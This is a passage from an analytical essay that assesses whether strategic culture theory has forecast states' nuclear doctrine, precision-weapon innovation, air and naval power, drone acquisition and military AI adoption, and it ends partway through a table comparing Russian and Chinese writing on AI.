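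He sorted the field into three groups. Some scholars study the culture of an armed service and use it to explain tactics and weapons. Others study national identity and use it to explain what a state wants, such as which territory it regards as its own. The middle group, scholars of strategic culture proper, use a nation's beliefs to explain its grand strategy or its way of war. Their work includes Snyder's on Soviet nuclear doctrine and a claim that Taoist and imperial traditions held back Chinese air power. The table shows why he thinks the middle group does worst.

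| Kind of culture | What scholars use it to explain | Rival beliefs inside the group | Cost of acting on a bad idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service culture | Tactics, operations, choice of weapons | Few, because the service trains and promotes for conformity | High, and visible in battle |
| National strategic culture | Grand strategy, ways of war | Many | High, and visible in war |
| National identity | Interests and goals | Many | Hard to trace to the idea |

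Explanations based on national strategic culture face two problems. A nation has many traditions, so leaders can pick one that suits a decision they have already made. War also pushes states towards strategies that work, whatever tradition they came from, a pressure Twomey calls "the crucible of conflict". The beliefs of a single armed service face the same pressure but are more uniform, which makes the first problem smaller. Beliefs about national identity are as varied as strategic ones, but they avoid the second problem because no battle will show whether Russia belongs to Europe or to Asia.

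His 2008 argument can be extended to AI. Few armed forces have fought a major war with or against advanced AI, so most states have not yet suffered from mistaken beliefs about it. If he is right, national beliefs should affect military AI most in countries at peace and least in countries fighting for survival.

His first objection to the research itself is that many of the outcomes it predicts have other sufficient explanations. Snyder traced a Soviet preference for pre-emption to a history of invasions. Another scholar found a similar preference in China, and the United States adopted preventive war after a single day of attacks in 2001. If three countries with such different pasts share the trait, it hardly needs a national explanation, and if one attack can produce it, it isn't deeply rooted. One book holds that Korea and Vietnam accept Chinese leadership for cultural reasons, but realists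 already expect weak states to go along with a strong neighbour. The American preference for technology over manpower also has an obvious material explanation.

Twomey thinks the distinctive predictions mostly failed. Several scholars expected a European strategic culture that would favour law and multilateral action over force. But Twomey cites Posen's 2006 finding that the richer European states were buying the same sorts of capability as the United States and building a military coalition through the European Union.

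He had also tested the idea on China's North Korea policy and its nuclear strategy. He looked for themes deeply rooted in Chinese culture that might matter, including attitudes to striking first, tolerance of hierarchy among states, and a preference for defence. He concluded that they had not shaped either policy "in any meaningful way". He called these easy tests, which a theory should pass if it works anywhere, and called the failures "damning".

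Two policies of one state can't refute a general theory, and a defender might say that the test used the wrong themes. But if defenders can always propose another theme, the theory can't be tested. In their 2023 NSI study of strategic culture, Kuznar, Heath and Popp observe that specialists on China tend to find little connection between strategic culture and behaviour, while specialists on Russia find a great deal. Perhaps culture shapes Russian policy more, or perhaps specialists on Russia accept weaker evidence.

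Twomey's critique clears strategic culture theory of the most serious charge, that it can't be shown wrong. He points out that scholars can put it through three-cornered tests, which compare two rival theories with each other and with the evidence. "It can be falsified," he writes, and he counts this in the theory's favor. He objects that it did badly in those tests.

Desch's workshop paper supports him with older failed forecasts. During the Cold War, some culturalists predicted disaster because they thought American habits of mind were unfit for a long struggle with the Soviet Union, but the United States won. A more recent forecast was half right. Kenneth Pollack had argued that Arab political culture made Arab armies poor at modern armoured warfare, and before the 2003 invasion of Iraq he predicted that American forces would have little difficulty overrunning the Iraqi army. They did,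 but many Iraqis then took up guerrilla war and proved good at it. Evidence about how Iraqi armies fought conventional battles did not show how Iraqis would fight after a defeat. Cultural forecasts about AI have the same limit, because beliefs that predict how an air force will use drones over a battlefield may not predict how the police or the secret service will use them.

Twomey rates work on national identity highly as explanation, but scholars who do this work seldom make predictions. The political scientist Ted Hopf, whom he admires, identified five themes in Soviet identity in 1955 and four in Russian identity in 1999, and declined to reduce them further. That leaves the culture of military services, which he thinks Legro and Kier studied successfully because they compared it with a clear realist alternative.

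He proposes two options for scholars of strategic culture. They could stop predicting and explain the past, in which case they should tell officials plainly that they have no forecasts. Or they could accept that each country has several strategic cultures and study the institutions that decide between them. The second option is close to Bloomfield's proposal and would suit a forecaster better. Until scholars take one of these options, he would put the subject in the "second tier of research priorities".

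### What defenders can say in reply

Some of the faults can be fixed. Kuznar, Heath and Popp reviewed 22 published definitions before writing their own, in which only traditional, repeated behaviour counts as culture. Their example is an army whose academies teach attacking in mass formations. The teaching and the habit are part of the culture, but the army's purchases are not, so a prediction about those purchases based on the culture can be wrong.

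This removes much of the circularity, but nobody has said how many repetitions make a tradition, so an analyst could wait until after the next drone strike to decide whether the previous ten years of strikes count as one. A correct forecast of another massed attack would also give the theory little support, since it only predicts continuity. A better forecast would use the habit to predict something new, for instance that this army will buy hundreds of thousands of cheap drones while its equally rich neighbour buys a few good ones.

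Kuznar, Heath and Popp call it an open question whether strategic culture influences behaviour at all, and they accept that material concerns may override it. But the model they propose is hard to test. A community's identity, values, norms and perceptions all reinforce one another, and the strength of each link varies from case to case, so an analyst can decide afterwards which link was strong and make the model fit almost any outcome.

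The same study reports that the scholars in the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's project, which began with the 2005 workshop, reached agreement on several points:

- Strategic cultures exist, and analysts can identify them systematically.
- They change, but more slowly than other political influences.
- They are only one of many influences on what a state does.
- Different groups inside a state may have different ones.

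The claim that deep beliefs change slowly is useful because it can be tested. A deep belief that reversed within two years, with no war or upheaval, would count against the theory.

However, this list comes from the volume of essays that followed in 2006. Stone and colleagues' record of the meeting itself shows more doubt. The participants could not agree on a definition, or even on whether they needed one. They also disagreed about cultural change. On Iran, Willis Stanley described a consistent outlook rooted in Persian and Shia history, while Vali Nasr stressed the war with Iraq and other recent events. Theo Farrell accepted that shocks can alter a culture but said scholars must treat it as fixed to use it as a cause. The organisers added that leaders choose from "a huge range of cultural narratives" to win support for their policies.

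The agreed points are probably true, but they also make it easy to explain away a failed prediction by citing another influence or a rival culture. People who concede these points should therefore make more specific predictions than people who don't.

The best reply is to settle on a cultural reading before looking at the outcome. Johnson recommends that researchers start from one specific security question and state openly how they gathered their evidence. She also passes on Ermarth's advice to check whether a government's speeches have matched its past conduct. A narrow question helps because it excludes most of a nation's history as evidence. For example, a researcher asking whether Russian air-defence officers will let software fire without approval would study training manuals, old firing procedures and the careers of officers who acted on their own, rather than the Mongols, the Orthodox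 Church and Stalingrad, which could all be cited in a general account of Russian strategic culture.

For future events, the analyst can write down the reading and the prediction beforehand and give them to someone else to judge against the result. Medical researchers register their trials in advance for a similar reason. Past events are harder to use because analysts already know how they ended. A partial solution is to give the old texts to readers who don't know the case and ask them to predict what the writers would do next.

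A Serbian example shows why it matters whether a cultural explanation comes before or after the event. In 1999 NATO planned a short bombing campaign because, by Johnson's account, American analysts expected Slobodan Milošević to give in within three days. She suggests that they would have judged him better had they understood the Serbian reverence for Prince Lazar, who fought a stronger enemy in 1389 and lost with honour. This is plausible, but she made the connection seven years later. An analyst who made it in early 1999 would still have had to predict how long Milošević would hold out, and the legend gives no basis for estimating the eleven weeks he took to accept terms.

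### Echevarria's case for giving up the concept

Antulio Echevarria, a historian at the US Army War College, argued in a 2013 article that four generations of scholars had failed to repair faults that were in the theory from the start. In his view, Snyder wrongly assumed that each nation's experiences are unique, when nations have shared wars, the Enlightenment and the Industrial Revolution. Scholars who search for cultural differences will therefore find them, whether or not the differences matter. Echevarria also objected to Snyder calling deep beliefs semipermanent, because he thinks a thing is either temporary or permanent.

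That last objection is too strict. Something semipermanent can still be stable enough to plan around, as a river's course is for people who build towns beside it. But a forecaster needs to know roughly how fast the beliefs change, and Snyder did not say.

Echevarria is more persuasive about how people use the concept. Robert Kagan wrote in 2002 that Americans are from Mars and Europeans are from Venus, meaning that Americans were more willing to use force. Echevarria thinks this perhaps described George W. Bush's administration, but not the ones immediately before and after it. If so, Kagan was describing one administration's policy rather than a lasting trait of American culture.

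*Strategic Culture Is Not a Silver Bullet* (Echevarria, 2017) responds to *Strategic Culture and Ways of War* (Hoffman, 2017), which reviewed Echevarria's book on the American way of war. Echevarria thinks culture is important, but he objects that history contains enough examples to prove almost any theory of strategic culture, and its opposite too. Most scholars also write their own definition, so their findings can't be combined. If ten studies of Chinese restraint use ten definitions, for example, an official has no track record to consult.

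His own book partly answers him. He looked at what the United States did in its wars, rather than what Americans wrote about war, and sorted its strategies into six types. The most frequent was removing a hostile leader, whereas Hoffman and others had stressed overwhelming force. He thus tested a common claim about American culture by applying one method to many wars, and found the claim inadequate. Other claims could be tested the same way.

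In 2013 he advised policymakers and strategists to avoid the concept "at least for another generation or two". This is sensible advice for a minister who would be relying on the concept to send people into danger. The risk is much lower for a forecaster who uses a cultural estimate alongside others and tracks how accurate they are.

### How much a correct prediction should count

The likelihood ratio is the standard measure of how far an outcome favours one theory over another. It is the probability of the outcome under one theory divided by its probability under the rival. An analyst who multiplies the odds they held before the event by this ratio gets the odds they should hold afterwards. All the numbers in the table are invented.

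| Situation | Chance according to culture | Chance according to threat model | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both theories expect the outcome | 90% | 85% | Favours culture 1.06 to 1 | Favours threat 1.5 to 1 |
| The theories disagree | 80% | 20% | Favours culture 4 to 1 | Favours threat 4 to 1 |
| The cultural reading has a theme for either result | 50% | 85% | Favours threat 1.7 to 1 | Favours culture 3.3 to 1 |

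An analyst with no initial preference between the two theories would start with 50% confidence in strategic culture theory. A successful prediction in the top row would raise that to about 51%, while one in the middle row would raise it to 80%.

Many small successes add up very slowly. Even if the cultural theory is exactly right and the outcome in the top row occurs nine times in ten, the tenth case cancels most of the support gained from the other nine. On average, the analyst would need about 127 independent cases to build the four-to-one lead that a single success in the middle row provides. Fewer than 127 states have serious military AI programmes, and fewer still are independent cases.

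The bottom row shows the effect of having a theme for every outcome. A theory that spreads its probability across the outcomes gains on a rival only when the rival is wrong, never by being right itself. Explaining a failed prediction by a convenient change in culture breaks the rule that the chances of a purchase happening and not happening must add up to 100%. An analyst who gives the purchase a 90% chance, sees it fail to happen and then says the culture had changed is in effect claiming 90% for both outcomes.

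### What a testable claim about military AI needs

A cultural claim about military AI can avoid all four faults if it meets six conditions.

1. It names the people whose beliefs matter and says when they held them. "The generals who approve targeting rules in 2027" will do, and "the Japanese" will not.
2. It describes those beliefs from evidence older than the decisions it predicts, and a second analyst who reads the same evidence separately reaches much the same description.
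3. It picks one outcome, a date and a visible threshold. For delegation to machines, the threshold might be a published targeting rule or a verified use in combat.
4. If the group holds conflicting beliefs, it says in advance which will prevail and why.
5. It lists the events that would show the culture had changed, such as a lost war or the dismissal of the senior staff. The failure of the prediction can't be one of them.
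6. It puts its probability beside those of a threat model and a capability model, preferably built by people who want those models to win.

Suppose that since the 1990s an army's manuals have required an officer to approve every strike on people, and courts have punished officers who skipped the step. A hostile neighbour already fields autonomous drones, and the country's own firms could build them. A cultural forecaster might give an 80% chance that the army's published rules will still require approval at the end of 2030, unless a war breaks out or the government replaces the general staff first. A forecaster using a threat-based model might give 20%. If the army drops the rule in 2029, at peace and under the same general staff, neither of the cultural forecaster's exceptions applies, and the threat-based forecast will have made the outcome four times as likely as the cultural one did.

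One such result would be weak evidence, since a claim with an 80% chance fails one time in five, but ten would be much stronger. Eight successes and two failures at these odds would favour the cultural explanation by about 4,000 to one if the ten armies decided independently. They wouldn't, because general staffs copy one another and allies write rules together, so the forecaster should choose armies from different alliances that buy from different suppliers.

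## The record on nuclear doctrine, precision weapons and drones

Scholars made cultural claims about nuclear weapons, precision weapons and air power long before anyone applied the theory to AI, and we now know much of what followed. None of those claims meets all six conditions for a testable claim, but we can still ask whether each one came before the outcome, how precise it was, what a forecaster relying on threat and capability would have expected, and what the states then did.

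### Snyder and limited nuclear war

In the 1977 report that launched the field, Snyder warned that Soviet leaders might not observe American ideas of restraint in a nuclear war. He gave this forecast no probability, and only a nuclear war could have tested it fully, but we can check how Soviet officers expected to fight one.

Most of the evidence comes from John Hines's interviews with Soviet generals, missile designers and party officials in the early 1990s. In *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), Hines, a former US Army officer and government analyst, compared their answers with what American analysts had believed at the time.

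The official Soviet position was what Snyder would have expected. Soviet officials wanted Americans to think that using even one nuclear weapon would bring a massive reply. Vitalii Kataev, who had worked in the Central Committee's defence department for 18 years, said the party and military leadership never accepted selective nuclear strikes, even on the battlefield. A former senior officer of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which would have launched most of the missiles, denied that it had ever planned or practised such strikes.

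The General Staff was less rigid. Until the mid-1970s, its main scenario for a major war had two phases, a massive nuclear exchange and then a land campaign to exploit it. From 1976, planners gradually introduced a sequence of four phases: conventional fighting, limited nuclear strikes, full-scale exchanges and a concluding period. By 1978 they were debating how to respond to a selective American strike in Europe. If the Americans fired 20 weapons, Soviet forces might fire 15 or 30, though the planners thought it would be best to fire an equal number at similar targets. General Andrian Danilevich, who advised the Chief of the General Staff on doctrine, described one package of six missiles aimed at Europe and two at the continental United States.

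The beliefs that Snyder called semipermanent were already shifting in the Soviet General Staff when he published. He had allowed for slow change and could not have known about secret planning, but a reader who concluded from his work that Soviet officers would not prepare for limited strikes would have been wrong.

He was right if he meant that the Soviets did not believe in a long, carefully controlled nuclear war. Their planners expected the limited phase to last a few days at most, and Hines found no evidence that they meant to trade a series of selective strikes. Danilevich admitted that those closest to the work did not know whether it could be done. Warner (1989) had reached a similar judgement before the interviews, in *Soviet Concepts and Capabilities for Limited Nuclear War*. He found that the Soviets were interested in limiting the use of nuclear weapons but rejected the idea that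 anyone could fight a highly limited nuclear war.

Nobody knows what the Soviet political leaders would have done. In a 1972 exercise, officers told Leonid Brezhnev that a simulated American attack had killed 80 million citizens, and asked him to press a button to retaliate. Danilevich recalled that Brezhnev's hand trembled and that he kept asking his defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise. The leadership did not take part in another nuclear exercise through 1990. When Hines asked Kataev how Brezhnev's inner circle would have responded to three American strikes on isolated military targets, Kataev thought for a long time and said he didn't know. Snyder's caveat that the pressures of a crisis might outweigh doctrine has held up better than his forecast.

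### Why the Soviet Union moved away from pre-emption

Snyder also associated Soviet strategic culture with striking first when war seemed imminent. In the 1960s Soviet commanders did rely on pre-emption, partly for cultural reasons. Many were veterans of 1941, and Andrei Grechko, the defence minister, reportedly said that waiting to be struck on the head would repeat the mistakes of that year.

But their missiles also gave them a reason to pre-empt. Crews needed five or six hours to fuel an early missile and another two or three to fit its warhead, so an American strike would have arrived before they could reply. Since memory and technology both favoured pre-emption, either alone could explain the policy of the 1960s.

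The next decade separates the two explanations better. In July 1969 the Defence Council, the top Soviet body for military policy, decided that the country should be able to strike second. By the mid-1970s crews could launch in about a minute, and engineers had built much stronger silos. The Soviet Union came to prefer launching its missiles once it detected an American launch, and it renounced pre-emption around 1980. Soviet leaders still remembered 1941, so the change is easier to attribute to better missiles and a growing fear of nuclear war than to culture. Culture may still explain some of the delay. Grechko opposed stronger silos and cancelled a mobile missile programme in 1968, and the military apparently never gave up pre-emption completely.

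The trait was not unique to the Soviet Union either. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, point out that American nuclear war plans consistently included a pre-emptive option. Each side feared that the other would strike first.

The interviews are imperfect evidence, because retired officers forget and had an interest in presenting their plans as defensive. IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, found that Soviet forces used nuclear weapons first in almost every nuclear exercise. Responding to similar evidence from East German archives, Hines says the exercises assumed NATO was already preparing to fire. If so, Soviet forces were practising pre-emption, not an unprovoked nuclear attack. In a real war, though, the difference would have depended on whether Soviet intelligence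 read NATO's preparations correctly.

Soviet weapons purchases are a poor guide to what Soviet strategists believed. At the 1969 meeting the Defence Council could not choose between two new missiles, so it ordered both. In the early 1970s, military analysts calculated that using even 2% of the available nuclear weapons would halt operations at the front for two days. The General Staff accepted their findings, but the Central Committee told it to go on modernising its battlefield nuclear weapons. Hines concluded that the arms industry often had more influence than the General Staff over how many weapons the country built. Andrew Marshall, whose Pentagon office sponsored the research, was not entirely persuaded. If Hines is right, even a perfect account of Soviet strategic culture would have predicted doctrine much better than it predicted purchases.

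James Schlesinger had similarly used both culture and capability to explain the earlier Soviet preference for shorter-range missiles. According to the National Institute for Public Policy, he thought these missiles were also easier to deploy for a country with limited resources and little experience of advanced research.

### What rival forecasters expected, and what Russia did later

American officials who reasoned from threat and capability did no better than Snyder at predicting Soviet planning for limited nuclear strikes. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, thought Moscow had no need for limited nuclear options because its conventional forces were stronger. His reasoning was sensible, and the Soviet General Staff did develop a plan to reach the Rhine without nuclear weapons, but it also prepared limited nuclear replies. A simple threat model, in which states prepare for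 whatever their enemies are preparing to do, would have predicted those replies, because the United States was developing selective strikes.

After the Soviet collapse, Russian doctrine moved further from Snyder's description. Ryan (2020) quotes a 2003 Russian policy document that defines de-escalation as forcing an enemy to stop fighting by threatening or carrying out "strikes of varying intensity", with conventional or nuclear weapons. An article in War on the Rocks describes a Russian strategy of "dosed" damage, applied step by step to convince an opponent that continuing to fight would do it too much harm. Within about a generation, Russia had openly adopted a version of the idea Snyder had thought alien to Soviet leaders.

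Russia's weaker conventional forces after 1991 are an obvious explanation for the strategy, since a state that expects to lose a conventional war has more use for a limited nuclear threat. But the War on the Rocks article denies that the strategy was simply a stopgap for conventional weakness, and Soviet planners had already spoken of "dosage" strikes in the late 1970s. The idea may therefore have survived within the General Staff through the Soviet collapse, which would be better evidence for organisational culture than for a national culture of all-out nuclear war.

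### Adamsky's three routes to precision warfare

The revolution in military affairs (RMA) is the change in warfare that many officers expected from combining precision weapons, sensors and information networks. The Soviet Union, the United States and Israel all knew about the relevant technology by the 1970s, but they approached it differently. Adamsky (2010), in *The Culture of Military Innovation*, found a different sequence in each country:

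- Soviet officers developed a theory of the new kind of war before their country had the weapons for it.
- The United States developed the weapons for about a decade before its officers rethought how to fight.
- Israel was the first to use the weapons in battle and the last to develop a theory.

Farley, in *Sunday Book Review*, begins with the 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, in which Egyptian troops used guided weapons to destroy Israeli forces that were much better trained. Both sides lost equipment so fast that armies fighting at that rate in Europe would soon have run out. American planners responded by buying more precision weapons, which they saw as a way to destroy more targets. Soviet theorists went further and concluded that if weapons could hit headquarters, supply lines and assembly areas from far away, a defender might cripple an attack before it started. Armies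 would then try to disrupt the enemy's whole system of movement and communication, and breaking through the front would matter less.

The Soviet economy could not supply the computers and sensors needed to put Soviet military theory into practice. The Americans had the technology but only began to think in similar terms in the early 1990s. Israel used precision weapons and sensors together in Lebanon in 1982, but by Farley's account its armed forces combined theory and technology only in the late 1990s.

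Adamsky's explanation comes from cultural psychology. People in some societies tend to reason holistically, looking first at the whole and how its parts relate, and are comfortable with contradictions. People in others tend to reason analytically, breaking a problem into pieces and solving each one. On this account, Russian culture encouraged the holistic style and American culture the analytical one. Officers learn their style long before they join a general staff, and then apply it to new weapons. A holistic thinker may see a new form of war in a few early missiles, while an analytical thinker improves the missile, then the radar, then the radio link, and recognizes the new form of war later.

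The evidence for the three sequences is strong. Adamsky used primary sources from each country that other scholars had been unable to consult. He also compared states that knew about the same technology, the kind of comparison that Gray thought impossible and Johnston recommended. The evidence linking styles of thought to military doctrine is weaker.

Israel is hard to classify. Its society has much in common with the holistic type, but Farley groups it with the United States because its officers were practical and came to theory late. A forecaster in 1975 would have had to choose between these two descriptions, which lead to opposite predictions. An explanation based on how Americans think also has trouble explaining why Marshall and a small group in his Pentagon office grasped the Soviet idea well before most of their fellow American colleagues. One based on particular organisations could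 account for this more easily.

Farley also objects that the three cases are parts of one story. Soviet officers were reacting to American weapons. According to *Contemporary Military Innovation*, Sapolsky's (2012) review of a later book that Adamsky co-edited, Marshall then brought the Soviet ideas into American debates. Israeli officers followed both countries. Each country's position in the sequence therefore depended partly on what the others had already done. The Americans, for example, had less need to develop their own theory once they could translate the Soviet one. As a result, the three cases provide less evidence than three independent cases would.

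Capability and threat also predict much of the sequence. A state with plenty of staff officers but no advanced electronics can still write about future war. One with a large electronics industry can build weapons before anyone agrees on what they are for. A state that is often at war will use the weapons it has. Sapolsky adds that Soviet officers feared the technology because they doubted they could match it. But neither a threat model nor a simple capability model would have predicted the American delay, which is left for culture to explain. The United States had the money, the weapons and a dangerous enemy, yet took years to see what its own weapons might do.

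The American delay would be stronger evidence for the theory if Adamsky had predicted it, but he was explaining events that had already happened. Farley doubts that the framework could predict adoption as well as it explains it. The Soviet theorists may also seem better forecasters than they were. Their theory suited a war between large modern armies. Israel's ideas about precision warfare worked badly against Hezbollah in 2006, and Farley suggests that such an enemy may lack the headquarters and supply networks that an army following the theory would attack.

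The framework implies that, with later technologies, Russian officers will publish ambitious theories of a new weapon before Russia can build it, and American forces will field it before they agree on what it changes. A capability model predicts the same pattern as long as Russia has the weaker technology industry. A technology in which Russia led would be a better test, because Adamsky's argument, unlike a capability model, would still predict that theory comes first.

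### Chinese air power and continental navies

Some scholars have used culture to explain why a country is bad at a whole branch of warfare. Twomey cites two examples. Jacqueline Newmyer traced China's backwardness in air power to Taoist ideas and norms from the imperial era. Gray wrote in his 1999 article that German and Russian strategic culture limited how well those countries could fight with surface ships.

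Newmyer's claim explained an existing weakness, so it was not a forecast. But if the weakness came from such old traditions, it should be slow to disappear, and it was already shrinking when Twomey published his critique in 2008. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Chinese Calculus* reports that China deployed its own F-10 fighter in 2004 and was still buying advanced Su-30s, a Soviet design. It also says that Beijing built up its forces more or less openly with American power in mind, and that Chinese officers had closely studied the American campaigns in Afghanistan and Iraq.

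In *China's Air and Space Revolutions*, the American analyst McCabe (2013) wrote about China as an emerging air and space power. China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017. The main change since the 1990s was in China's wealth and industry, not its Taoist heritage. China's lasting trouble with jet engines also fits an explanation based on capability.

In a later chapter that Sapolsky reviews, Newmyer portrayed a Chinese military closer to what a threat model expects. It took American doctrine seriously, both to counter it and to claim similar abilities for itself. Cultural traditions might still affect how Chinese pilots fight or how much freedom their commanders allow them, but that is a narrower claim, and counts of modern aircraft aren't enough to show whether it's true.

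Gray's claim has fared better. Russia has not become a leading surface naval power since 1999, and in April 2022 Ukraine, which has almost no navy, sank the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, the *Moskva*, with missiles. Germany has kept a small fleet and relied on its allies. A 1999 forecast that both countries would remain second-rate at surface warfare would have been right.

But geography predicts the same result. Both countries had long land borders to defend and awkward routes to the open ocean, so each had good reason to spend more on its army. Twomey notes that Gray did not dispute such material explanations. The claim is also hard to refute because it is about skill rather than numbers. Germany built a huge battle fleet before 1914, and the Soviet Union built a large ocean-going navy during the Cold War, but Gray could accept both facts and still say that neither country was good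 at using its ships.

China also had long land borders and, for most of the twentieth century, a weak navy. An analyst who applied Gray's reasoning to China in 1999 would have expected it to remain a mediocre sea power. It now has more warships than any other country. China made this change within a generation, when it had money, the world's largest shipbuilding industry and a maritime rival. This suggests that these three factors would have been better predictors than a continental tradition. Gray could still be right about Russia and Germany, neither of which had the same combination.

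### Which states acquired armed drones

Drones give researchers enough cases for statistical analysis. The Center for a New American Security's *Drone Proliferation*, written for the first Trump administration, counted more than 30 countries that had or were developing armed drones and at least 90 with unarmed ones. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Rising Demand and Proliferating Supply of Military UAS* found that international transfers of military drones and loitering munitions (weapons that circle until they find a target) rose from 736 in 2001–2010 to 1,734 in 2011–2020. When 90 countries with very different histories own a technology, their cultures can't explain much about who owns it. Culture could explain more about who owns armed drones, because most countries did not have them.

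Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017), in *Droning On*, built the first systematic dataset on the spread of drones. They wanted to know whether states acquire drones because they have an interest in them or because they have the capacity. Their measures of interest included territorial disputes and terrorism, and they also looked at regime type and technological capacity. They reported three main results:

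- States facing territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to seek drones.
- Democracies and autocracies were both more likely to develop armed drones than regimes that mix features of the two.
- Technological capacity was a strong predictor of which states obtained the most sophisticated drones.

The first and third results support threat and capability models. The second doesn't fully fit either model. Fuhrmann and Horowitz suggest that democracies and autocracies have different reasons to want armed drones. For example, an elected government may want to avoid risking its troops, while a dictator may distrust his officers.

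In *Who's prone to drone?*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) studied the spread of armed drones from 1994 to 2019 and again found that threats such as terrorism only partly explained it. Regime type made no significant difference until about 2010. After that, non-democracies became more likely to seek and obtain armed drones, largely because China began to export them. An analyst studying the Gulf states' attitudes to force in 2005 would not have learned that China would soon start selling armed drones.

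They also found that states seeking status were more likely to pursue armed drones. This is the closest either study comes to a cultural variable, since which weapons are prestigious depends on shared beliefs. But many states with different strategic cultures want prestige, and wanting it is different from having an inherited view of when and how to use force. Neither study reports a result for strategic culture itself.

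The absence of a result is not evidence that culture had no effect. Regime type might capture some of its effect, if autocrats and their generals tend to share beliefs about violence. More importantly, both studies show only who sought or obtained drones, not how much freedom operators had to fire them or which limits governments accepted. Cultural theorists have most to say about those last two outcomes. Germany, for instance, could afford armed drones long before it agreed to have them, and neither wealth nor technology would explain the delay.

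Researchers could test culture directly by adding blind ratings of each state's beliefs about force, based on texts from before 1994, and checking whether the predictions improve. This would take a lot of work, but less than projects that scholars of strategic culture have spent decades on, and it would be more likely to produce a clear result.

### When non-cultural forecasts fail

Forecasts that ignore culture have also been wrong. Fuhrmann and Horowitz cite a 2014 article on the news site Defense One headlined "Every Country Will Have Armed Drones Within Ten Years". That forecast was specific enough to test, and it was wrong because armed drones spread quickly but not to every country.

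A more careful forecast made the opposite mistake and underestimated drones. In *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* (2016), Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann argued that armed drones would not be decisive in wars between states because air defences could shoot them down. They expected governments to use drones mainly against terrorists and domestic opponents. This was a good description of the large, slow aircraft most people then had in mind. But drones became central to the war in Ukraine, where both sides used cheap ones in numbers that air defences struggled to stop.

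The war also changed who sold drones to whom. Udinmwen (2026), in *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran's went to Russia*, cites Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures that rank the United States first and Iran second among drone exporters over the past few years. Shephard's *The 2020s* projects that annual spending on military drones will rise from $2.9 billion in 2020 to $16.3 billion by 2028, with Europe leading the growth. Predicting that figure from European attitudes to force or the number of European engineers in 2016 would also have required a forecast of the war.

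### How past forecasts fared

In 2006, Gray judged it possible but unlikely that American forces would become excellent at irregular warfare, a forecast that came closer than most to outperforming a capability model. A forecast based on money and technology might have been more hopeful. American units did adapt in parts of Iraq, according to a study by James Russell that Sapolsky reviews, and Farrell found that British brigades in Afghanistan relearned similar skills during their tours. Yet the Taliban retook Afghanistan in 2021. Gray seems to have been more right than wrong, but the defeat had several causes, including a weak Afghan government.

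The table includes this forecast and two from earlier in the debate, Kenneth Pollack's on Iraq and one by scholars who expected a distinctive European strategic culture. The final row is a non-cultural forecast for comparison. None of the cultural forecasts included both a date and a probability.

| Claim | A true forecast? | What threat and capability suggested | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
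| Snyder, 1977: Soviet leaders might not observe limits in a nuclear war | Yes, but with no probability | Moscow would prepare an answer to American selective strikes | Planners prepared limited replies but doubted that they would work; no war tested them |
| Gray, 1999: culture limits German and Russian skill with surface ships | Only by implication | Both would put their armies first | Neither became a leading surface power |
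| Pollack, before the 2003 invasion: the Iraqi army would be easy to overrun | Yes | The same, given American superiority | Right about the invasion; Iraqi guerrillas then fought well |
| Several scholars, by 2008: Europe would favour law and multilateral action over force | Yes, but vague | European states would build up military power | Richer states bought capabilities like America's |
| Gray, 2006: American forces were unlikely to excel at irregular warfare | Yes, but with no date or measure | Unclear: great resources, but a determined enemy | Some units adapted; the Taliban won in Afghanistan |
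| Newmyer, by 2008: old traditions explain China's weak air power | No; it explained an existing weakness | Improvement as China grew richer | China became a major air power |
| Adamsky, 2010: styles of thought explain who theorised, built and used precision weapons first | No; he knew the outcome | Much of the same sequence, but not the American delay | The explanation fits, but it has not yet faced a clear test |
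| Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2016: drones would not decide wars between states | Yes; not a cultural claim | This was itself a capability forecast | Cheap drones became central to the war in Ukraine |

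## How the United States, China and Russia have adopted military AI

The chapter by Theo Farrell and Kenneth Payne is the most direct attempt to apply strategic culture theory to AI. They expected culture to matter within armed services, nations and groups of states, and they noted early signs that the United States, Russia and China were developing and using military AI differently. They also thought that soldiers and scientists in several countries might come to agree on which uses are effective and acceptable. Because the theory allows for both difference and convergence, a forecaster has to say in advance where to expect each.

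In a 2021 interview with the Carnegie Council, an American institute for ethics in international affairs, Payne called culture "really slippery" and said that secrecy, hype and the newness of AI made solid judgements difficult. He still contrasted the two leading powers. American AI had developed among government funders, venture capitalists, universities and start-ups, which he linked to traditions of individualism, nonconformity and impartial law. China had started later but was spending heavily, and its authoritarian government already used AI to control the population. He was unsure whether China could innovate as well as it could imitate.

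### Expectations on the five outcomes

Payne mainly contrasts how countries develop AI. To predict what armed forces will do with it, we can add other scholars' findings about earlier weapons. Adamsky examines which comes first in each country, theory or technology. Schneider and MacDonald describe an American wish to avoid casualties, and Stevens finds a preference for surprise attack in China. The table gives the expectations that seem to follow.

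| Outcome | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and amount of buying | Buys early and in bulk from private firms | Spends heavily under state direction and imitates more than it invents | Buys little until long after its officers have written about AI |
| First tasks | Sparing its own soldiers and striking precisely | Surveillance and the preparation of a surprise opening strike | Central command systems and information warfare |
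| Delegation to machines | Allows it within written rules | Allows little, because the Party wants to control important decisions | Allows little, because senior commanders want to keep control |
| Doctrine and organisation | New doctrine follows the equipment | Doctrine grows out of Chinese traditions | Ambitious doctrine comes before the equipment |
| Limits accepted | Accepts legal and ethical rules for its own forces | Supports limits in public and presents its weapons as defensive | Rejects limits that might weaken it as a great power |

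These expectations have no dates or probabilities, and another analyst could fill in some cells differently, for example by arguing that a party that distrusts its officers might delegate more to machines. But the expectations are specific enough that events could contradict several of them.

### What Russian and Chinese officers write

*A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) compares what Russian and Chinese military writers say about AI. Puranen and Kukkola collected Russian journals and official documents, and Chinese books, academic articles and newspapers, from January 2014 to October 2024. They coded the passages on AI, grouped them by theme and reduced the themes to seven Russian and six Chinese "core assumptions". The table pairs those that overlap.

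| Subject | Russian assumption | Chinese assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Command | AI will make command faster and better informed | AI will transform the networks that link sensors, commanders and weapons |
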